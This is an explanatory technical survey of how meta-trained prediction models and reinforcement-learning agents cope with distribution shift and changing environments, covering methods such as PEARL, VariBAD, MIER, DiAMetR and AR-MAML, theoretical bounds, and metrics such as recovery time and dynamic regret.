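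The developer of a PFN can instead include the shift in the prior. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs generated artificial tables in which the test rows come from a different group than the training rows. The model improved on its predecessor on both kinds of split. On these splits, it now trails tuned conventional networks only when the evaluation includes tables with more than 100,000 rows.

The effect of the simulated groups is hard to isolate because TabPFN-3.5 is also twice as wide as its predecessor and encodes the table's cells differently. Prior Labs also gave its models the group identifier on some of the grouped datasets, whereas the original benchmark removed it. Purucker and colleagues had found that an earlier TabPFN improved substantially without the benchmark's special treatment of group identifiers, so the changed test may partly explain why the gap to conventional methods shrank.

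A developer could simulate drift in a similar way, by generating tables whose labelling rule changes over time and giving the network the dates. The network would learn to discount old rows, which should work if real drift resembles the simulated drift. If the simulated rules change slowly and a real one changes overnight, the prior is wrong about how tasks change, and the network may rely on outdated rows for too long.

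## How meta-trained agents perform when environments change

An agent that acts for reward observes only the results of its own actions. If its prior makes an action look worthless, the agent may never try it and so never collect the data that would correct the prior. A network that forecasts coin flips avoids this problem because it receives the result of every flip, including those it forecast badly.

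### How an agent's choices limit its evidence

Suppose an agent makes 100 choices with the same coin. Each time, it can take a safe payment of 0.6 or flip the coin, which pays 1 for heads and nothing for tails. The coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and both kinds are equally likely. Without knowing which coin it has, the agent can expect 0.5 from a flip, so an agent that considers only the next payment always takes the safe one and ends with 60. A better agent flips five times, keeps flipping if at least three land heads, and otherwise takes the safe payment for the remaining choices. It earns about 67 on average, because the first five flips earn only 0.5 less on average than five safe payments and usually reveal which coin it has.

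Now suppose 99% of the coins in meta-training were tails-heavy. The first flip is then worth 0.206 on average, 0.394 less than the safe payment. Finding a heads-heavy coin would add 0.2 to each of the 99 remaining choices, but this happens in only 1% of cases, so the information is worth at most 0.198. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore never flips. If the mint starts making only heads-heavy coins, this agent still earns 60 per coin when it could earn about 80. A forecaster with the same prior would see the flips anyway, and after four heads in a row would conclude that the coin was probably heads-heavy. The agent sees no flips, so even a perfect change detector would have no data from which to detect the change.

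An agent can miss a task switch in the same way. In MOCA's bandit test, for example, the safe action gave no evidence that the radius had shrunk.

### Task beliefs and exploration

Many meta-reinforcement-learning agents maintain a belief about the current task and use it to choose actions. In the notation used earlier for tasks, Run and Ding give the belief after a context as

b(τ) ∝ p(τ) × ∏ P_τ(o′, r | o, a)

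where the product runs over the steps in the context. At each step the agent observes o, takes action a, receives reward r and then observes o′. The formula leaves out the probability of the action itself. The agent chose the action without knowing the task, so only the consequences carry information about it.

PEARL, which Rakelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, approximates this belief with an encoder network. The encoder turns each step into a Gaussian over a vector z that represents the task, and multiplies these Gaussians. The agent then applies Thompson sampling to tasks instead of reward functions, drawing one z from the product, acting for a whole episode as if that z were correct, and then updating the belief.

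VariBAD (Zintgraf et al., 2020) uses a recurrent network to update its belief about the task after every step. The policy receives the mean and variance of this belief, so it can act differently when uncertainty is high. Training maximises reward over all the episodes in a task, which allows the policy to learn actions whose only benefit is the information they provide.

An agent that samples one possible task per episode can explore quite differently from one trained like VariBAD. Suppose a reward lies at one of ten spots on a circle, and each episode starts at the centre. The sampling agent picks one spot per episode and goes there, so it needs 5.5 episodes on average to find the reward. The agent trained like VariBAD can learn to walk around the circle and check all ten spots in the first episode, if the episode is long enough.

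Thompson sampling has an advantage in the coin example, though. With a 1% belief in the heads-heavy coin, an agent that samples afresh before each choice flips about once in 100 choices. On ordinary tails-heavy coins this wastes about 0.4, but it gives the agent a chance to notice that the mint has changed, and the Bayes-optimal agent has no such chance. Run and Ding's formula for the ideal policy weights each task's best action by the belief in that task, so it also describes Thompson sampling and not the fully Bayes-optimal agent, which accounts for the value of information.

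PEARL and VariBAD depend on a learned encoder, which may produce a meaningless belief on an unfamiliar task. Their exploration is also fitted to the training tasks. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot meta-trained to search a region for a hidden target. The robot searches that region efficiently but explores poorly when the target lies slightly outside it. Researchers proposed several remedies for such failures between 2020 and 2025.

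### Adapting a model and relabelling old experience

Mendonca, Geng and colleagues introduced MIER (model identification and experience relabelling) in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (2020). MIER trains a network to predict the next state s′ and the reward r from the current state s and action a. The prediction p̂(s′, r | s, a; θ, φ) depends on shared weights θ and on a list φ of five numbers that represents the task. After the agent has collected some data from a new task, MAML-style gradient steps adjust φ alone:

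φ ← φ − α∇_φ E[−log p̂(s′, r | s, a; θ, φ)]

The policy receives the state and the adapted φ. Since φ is meant to contain everything that distinguishes tasks, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the policy, and only the predictive model needs meta-learning.

Mendonca and colleagues chose to adapt a model because they could not get MAML to work with value functions, even in the easiest environment. A *value function*, which many efficient algorithms learn, estimates the total future reward from each action. Each update passes information about rewards back by one time step, so in a 200-step episode it takes at least 200 updates for a reward at the end to affect the estimate at the start. MAML allows only a few gradient steps. A model that predicts one step ahead doesn't have this problem.

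On an unfamiliar task, the adapted φ may be unlike any the policy was trained on. In that case, MIER continues training the policy on altered data from old tasks. It takes states from that data, chooses actions with the current policy, and predicts the next states and rewards with the adapted model. If only the reward differs between tasks, it keeps the recorded actions and next states and replaces only the rewards.

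For example, a simulated cheetah might have to run at a target speed, with a reward of minus the difference between its speed and the target. In an old task with a target of 1 m/s, it ran at 2.8 m/s at one moment and received −1.8. If the new target is 3 m/s, the reward for the same moment is −0.2. That moment is now a useful example for the new task, and the agent doesn't have to run again to obtain it. The model never predicts more than one step from a recorded state, so its errors don't accumulate over a long imagined run.

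An earlier method, MQL, reused old data by giving more weight to steps that were likely under the new task. This fails when the old steps are impossible in the new task, because they get zero weight. Relabelling can still use the states from those steps.

The experiments used the MuJoCo physics simulator, with three training runs per method. The agent had one or two episodes (200 or 400 steps) of data from each new task. In one test, the cheetah trained on target speeds up to 1.5 m/s and was tested on targets between 2.5 and 3 m/s. In another, a four-legged "ant" trained on directions covering three quarters of a circle and was tested on the remaining quarter. Other tests reversed the controls of some joints, always including one that had never been reversed in training. MIER achieved higher returns than PEARL and MAML on these tasks. On the ant with reversed joints, MIER without relabelling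 did only about as well as PEARL, so the advantage came from relabelling. In the speed and direction tests, every method did worse as tasks moved further from the training range.

Gradient descent can keep improving the model on any new task, but only with data from what the agent has done. In the coin example, an agent that never flips would give the model no data on flips. The old records also cover a limited range of states. A cheetah that practised running at up to 1.5 m/s probably left few records of running at 3 m/s. As a safeguard, MIER sets aside a fifth of the new data and generates artificial experience only if the model predicts that part well enough. This catches overfitting but can't reveal whether the data omit something important.

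### Policies for progressively larger shifts

MIER retrains its policy after meeting a new task. Ajay and colleagues instead prepare several policies in advance. Each policy solves

min over π, max over q: E_q[regret(π)], subject to D(p_train ‖ q) ≤ ε

where regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy for the task, and D measures how far a task distribution q is from the training distribution. The policy must do well even on the worst distribution within distance ε. A policy with ε = 0 prepares only for the training distribution, and a larger ε covers larger shifts.

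A large ε has a drawback, which Ajay and colleagues analyse in a simple search problem. Suppose there are 100 possible goals and the agent can check one per episode. If it checks goal g with a fixed probability d(g), it needs 1/d(g) episodes on average to find g. Checking goals in proportion to how likely they are takes 100 episodes on average, the same as checking them all equally often. The agent does best when d(g) is proportional to the square root of the goal's probability, which means checking unlikely goals more often than their probability alone would suggest.

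Now suppose ten of the goals lie in a familiar region, which contains the target 99% of the time in training. After deployment, the target lies outside this region half the time. The table shows the average number of episodes each search policy needs.

| Search policy | Target outside 1% of the time | Target outside 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Best for 1% | 17 | 201 |
| Best for 50% | 41 | 80 |

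The unprepared policy takes two and a half times as long as necessary after the shift, but the prepared policy is almost as inefficient if there is no shift. If the target was always inside the region during training, the unprepared policy never searches outside it, so its expected search time after the shift is infinite.

DiAMetR therefore trains policies for a range of values of ε and chooses among them after deployment. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem and uses Thompson sampling to find the policy with the highest return. The spacing between neighbouring values of ε limits how poorly the best available policy can match the actual shift.

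To train on tasks outside the training distribution, the developer also has to create them. DiAMetR learns a generative model that turns a list of numbers into a reward function or a set of dynamics. An adversary then moves the distribution of these numbers towards tasks the policy handles badly, within the limit set by ε. The generative model assumes that reward depends on distance from a single location in the navigation tasks, and that wind adds a constant push in the wind tasks. Performance after a shift was worse with a generic model that lacked these assumptions, so the method works best if the developer already knows how tasks can differ.

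Ajay and colleagues tested DiAMetR on simulated navigation, object localisation and block pushing. In one environment, targets lay up to 0.5 units from the start in training and up to 0.7 in testing. DiAMetR used 250 trials, usually of two episodes each, to choose a policy for the new distribution. The comparison methods, which included VariBAD and a version of RL², could train further on the same number of trials. DiAMetR matched or beat them. Its performance fell as the shift grew, but its advantage over them increased. The extra training hardly helped the other methods, which is unsurprising because they had needed about 37,500 trials to learn the original distribution.

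DiAMetR took 30,000 simulated steps to choose a policy for a simple point robot. After that, the robot needed one 60-step episode of exploration to solve each new task. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm needed more than a million steps, even after pretraining on the old tasks. These figures don't include meta-training all of DiAMetR's policies.

The benefit of choosing among policies depended on the setting. When the ant received a reward at every step for getting closer to the target, a single policy with a medium ε did about as well as choosing among several, probably because the ant needed less exploration. Ajay and colleagues also tried policies each specialised in a separate ring of targets. These did best when the test targets lay in one ring, but did no better than RL² on discs that also included the familiar region.

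DiAMetR assumes that the task distribution shifts once and then stays fixed. If the distribution changes again, the rewards recorded for each policy become misleading, and the method has to restart its selection or let new results gradually outweigh the old ones. For the ant, 250 trials amount to 100,000 steps.

### Generating difficult task distributions

An adversary can also improve a single meta-learner. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation*, describe tasks by a few known quantities, such as the mass and length of a pendulum. A *normalising flow*, a network that transforms one distribution into another through reversible steps, changes how often each combination occurs in training. Because the steps are reversible, the program can calculate the exact probability density of every task. The objective for their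 method, AR-MAML, is

min over θ, max over ψ: E_{p_ψ}[loss after adaptation], subject to D_KL(p₀ ‖ p_ψ) ≤ δ

where θ are the meta-learner's weights, ψ the flow's weights, p₀ the developer's initial task distribution and p_ψ the transformed one. Training alternates between a step that lowers the meta-learner's loss and a step that shifts the tasks to raise it.

The constraint stops the flow from excluding easy tasks. If 10% of pendulums are hard to predict, raising their share to 50% gives a KL divergence of 0.37 nats. Raising it to 100% would make the divergence infinite, because the easy tasks, which occur under p₀, would have zero probability.

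Most of the numerical results concern prediction. The table gives the mean squared error on sine curves after five examples, starting from a uniform task distribution.

| Test tasks | MAML | AR-MAML |
|---|---|---|
| Initial distribution, all tasks | 0.499 | 0.459 |
| Initial distribution, worst half | 0.858 | 0.782 |
| Adversarial distribution, all tasks | 0.508 | 0.405 |
| Adversarial distribution, worst half | 0.883 | 0.671 |

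The improvement on the adversarial distribution, about 20% on average, overstates AR-MAML's advantage because AR-MAML's own adversary produced that distribution, so AR-MAML had trained on similar tasks and MAML had not. MAML's error is also almost the same on both distributions, so the adversarial one isn't much harder in general. The 8% improvement on the initial distribution is more convincing. For predicting how a pendulum moves, the corresponding gain was 3%, and when the initial distribution was normal instead of uniform, another robust version of MAML did slightly better than AR-MAML.

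Wang and colleagues also trained a simulated point robot and a simulated ant to reach hidden positions. AR-MAML achieved higher returns than the other versions of MAML, on average and on the worst half of tasks. But the flow only changes how common tasks are within a range the developer chose, so this training doesn't prepare agents for tasks outside that range. Wang and colleagues add that the adversary may concentrate on some hard tasks and miss others.

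None of these three research groups tested a physical robot or a deployed system. Their test tasks also stayed fixed while the agent adapted, so the results don't show how quickly an agent would recover if the environment changed during an episode.

### Bounds on the loss from a shift

More recent theory asks how large the loss from a shift can be. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the expected drop from an agent's return on its training environments to its return in a new set of environments. For rewards between 0 and 1, the drop is at most

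[√(2D) + √(2I(θ; M₁, …, Mₙ)/n) + √(2Σᵢ I(φᵢ; Mᵢ | θ)/n)] / (1 − γ)

Here M₁ to Mₙ are the training environments, θ is the set of meta-learned parameters, and φᵢ is the adapted policy for environment i. D is the KL divergence from the training distribution to the new one. A reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one, so when γ is close to 1, the agent plans far ahead and the bound is larger.

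The second term measures how much the meta-learner depends on the particular environments it trained on, and it shrinks with more of them. The third term measures how much each adapted policy depends on its own environment, and it need not vanish even with infinitely many. Neither term depends on the shift. For that part, Liu shows that

D ≤ D_start + (H + 1) × max(D_dynamics + D_reward)

where H is the episode length and the maximum is over all states and actions. Earlier bounds used a single distance for the whole environment. This one separates changes in where the agent starts, in how its actions work and in what earns reward. A change in the starting position counts once per episode, while a change in the dynamics or rewards can affect every step.

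The bound quickly becomes too large to be useful. The total discounted return can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) in a very long episode, so the bound is uninformative once D reaches 0.5 nats. In a 200-step episode, the second formula gives a D below that level only if the dynamics and rewards together diverge by less than 0.0025 nats for every state and action. If the next state has Gaussian noise, that is equivalent to shifting its mean by about 7% of a standard deviation. With deterministic rewards or dynamics, any change makes the divergence infinite, so the bound couldn't cover a cheetah whose target speed rises from 1 to 3 m/s.

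Liu derives a different bound, which avoids the infinite divergence, for agents that train on a broad set of tasks and then face a narrow part of it. The bound suggests that adding training tasks may not help unless enough of them resemble the target tasks. Goddard and colleagues found that a wider range of training tasks helped transformers, but their result concerned tasks outside the narrow range, so it doesn't contradict Liu's. Liu's paper reports no experiments, and a weak guarantee doesn't imply that an agent will do badly.

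### From changing weights to changing context

In much of the work that followed the three remedies, an agent's weights stay fixed after training and the agent adapts through its context, as RL² does. This approach is called *in-context reinforcement learning*. Run and Ding's July 2026 survey of the field examines what happens when the environment changes while the context is still accumulating.

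One influential method is *algorithm distillation*, which trains a transformer on complete records of another algorithm learning a task. These records contain early mistakes followed by better actions, and the transformer learns to improve similarly on new tasks. If the environment stayed the same throughout the records, the transformer may also learn to keep relying on whatever earned high rewards earlier. This is a realistic concern because, in Feder and Urbanke's prediction experiments, transformers trained without switches adapted slowly when one occurred.

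Other agents search a store of past experience and add the most relevant parts to the context. The search rule determines how they respond to a change. An agent that ranks experience by similarity to the current situation may retrieve examples from before the rewards changed. One that ranks by reward may retrieve old successes that would now be failures, and one that ranks by recency performs poorly when an old environment returns.

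Some in-context agents still infer a model of the environment, as MIER did, and use it to plan. Run and Ding point out that such a model helps to find the cause of a failure. If the agent predicts the new environment correctly but acts badly, the problem is in its planning. If it still predicts the old environment, it has failed to adapt.

### Outdated context

Run and Ding define the value of an item in the context as the expected return with that item minus the expected return without it. An item is outdated if its value has become negative, however recent it is.

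In the earlier choice between a safe 0.6 and a flip, suppose the agent has seen eight heads and two tails, and someone then swaps the heads-heavy coin for a tails-heavy one. An agent that trusts the old flips keeps choosing to flip and earns an average of 0.2 per choice. Without those flips, it would put the odds at 50:50 and take the safe 0.6 if it considered only the next payment. The old flips therefore reduce its average payment on the next choice by 0.4. If the heads-heavy coin returns, the same ten flips increase that payment by 0.2.

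The definition doesn't work as well for single items. If the agent forgets only one of the ten flips, it is still almost certain that the coin is heads-heavy, so it makes the same choice. Each flip therefore has a value of zero, although all ten together do considerable harm. A test for outdated context therefore has to remove or replace whole blocks of experience. The values also depend on the true current environment, which the agent doesn't know, so the definition is more useful to a researcher evaluating an agent than to the agent itself.

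To test whether old experience slows an agent's recovery from a change, Run and Ding recommend varying the amount of experience from before the change while holding the amount from after it fixed. If the agent recovers more slowly with more old experience, it is relying on the old data for too long. They also propose comparing the full history with a recent portion and with a history cut at the true change point.

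Run and Ding argue that an agent with memory should be tested on at least one case where it has to discard old experience and one where it has to recover it. Testing only permanent changes would favour an agent that forgets everything old, and testing only recurring environments would favour one that keeps everything.

They also recommend that researchers state what changes, how it changes over time and how directly the agent can observe it. An announced change in the reward mainly tests whether the agent follows the announcement, while a hidden change in the dynamics tests whether it can infer the new conditions from the results of its actions. If a change reverses the controls, even old records of good actions become misleading, because the same command now has a different effect.

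### Average return and recovery time

Agents with the same average return can respond very differently to a change. Suppose the environment changes halfway through a 1,000-step run in which the best possible agent earns 1 at every step. Agent A earns 0.9 per step, except for the 10 steps after the change, when it earns nothing. Agent B earns 0.99 per step but earns nothing for 100 steps after the change. Both earn 891 in total, although B takes ten times as long to recover. If a robot could be damaged while it performs badly, A might be much safer.

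Run and Ding propose measuring recovery time directly. If the change happens at step t₀, the recovery time is the smallest k for which

average reward from t₀ + k to t₀ + k + w − 1 ≥ α × the best agent's average over the same steps

where w is the number of steps to average over and α is the share of the best possible performance that counts as recovery. With w = 10 and α = 0.8, the recovery time is 9 steps for A and 99 for B. They are slightly shorter than the actual gaps because the averaging window can include one bad step. With α = 0.95, B recovers after 100 steps and A never does, because it earns only 0.9 even in normal conditions. A single recovery time can therefore mislead too, and a researcher should also report performance before the change.

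Another measure is *dynamic regret*, the total reward lost compared with an agent that always uses the best policy for the current environment. It improves on comparisons with a single fixed policy. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 1 in the first half of a test and 0 in the second half, and the right lever does the reverse. An agent that always pulls the left lever does as well as any fixed policy, but it earns half as much reward as an agent that switches levers halfway through.

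Even so, dynamic regret over the whole test doesn't distinguish agents A and B, because both lose 109 compared with the best agent. Over the 100 steps after the change, A loses 19 and B loses 100. The most informative result is the full curve of performance over time, or the regret calculated separately for the period after each change.

Averages across many runs can also hide problems. Suppose each step multiplies an agent's resources by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average over many agents grows by 5% per step, but a typical agent loses about 5%, because a gain and a loss together multiply its resources by 0.9. Run and Ding raise this concern for in-context agents in particular, because early bad luck also affects what remains in an agent's context and therefore its later decisions.

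### Evidence from changes during an episode

Direct evidence on recovery is still limited, because many evaluations test only new tasks or longer contexts. In an experiment by Rentschler and Roberts (2025), a transformer trained by reinforcement learning adapted to changing conditions in a simple grid world. Run and Ding regard this result as a proof of concept. Many studies of language-model agents report neither performance over time nor a comparison with an agent without memory, so a good final score doesn't show how the agent responded to a change.

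Some work now includes environment changes in the training data. Run and Ding recommend that individual training contexts contain experience from both before and after a change, with rewards that favour actions suited to the new conditions. Training on many different tasks doesn't provide this practice if each context comes from a single unchanging task. The changes in training also have to resemble those the agent will face after deployment. An agent that has practised only with changing rewards may have no useful response when its controls change.

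Yadav and colleagues tested recovery on a physical quadrotor, but their system used an explicit change detector and kept updating its model in flight. Their results aren't evidence that an agent with fixed weights would recover from the same change by using its context.
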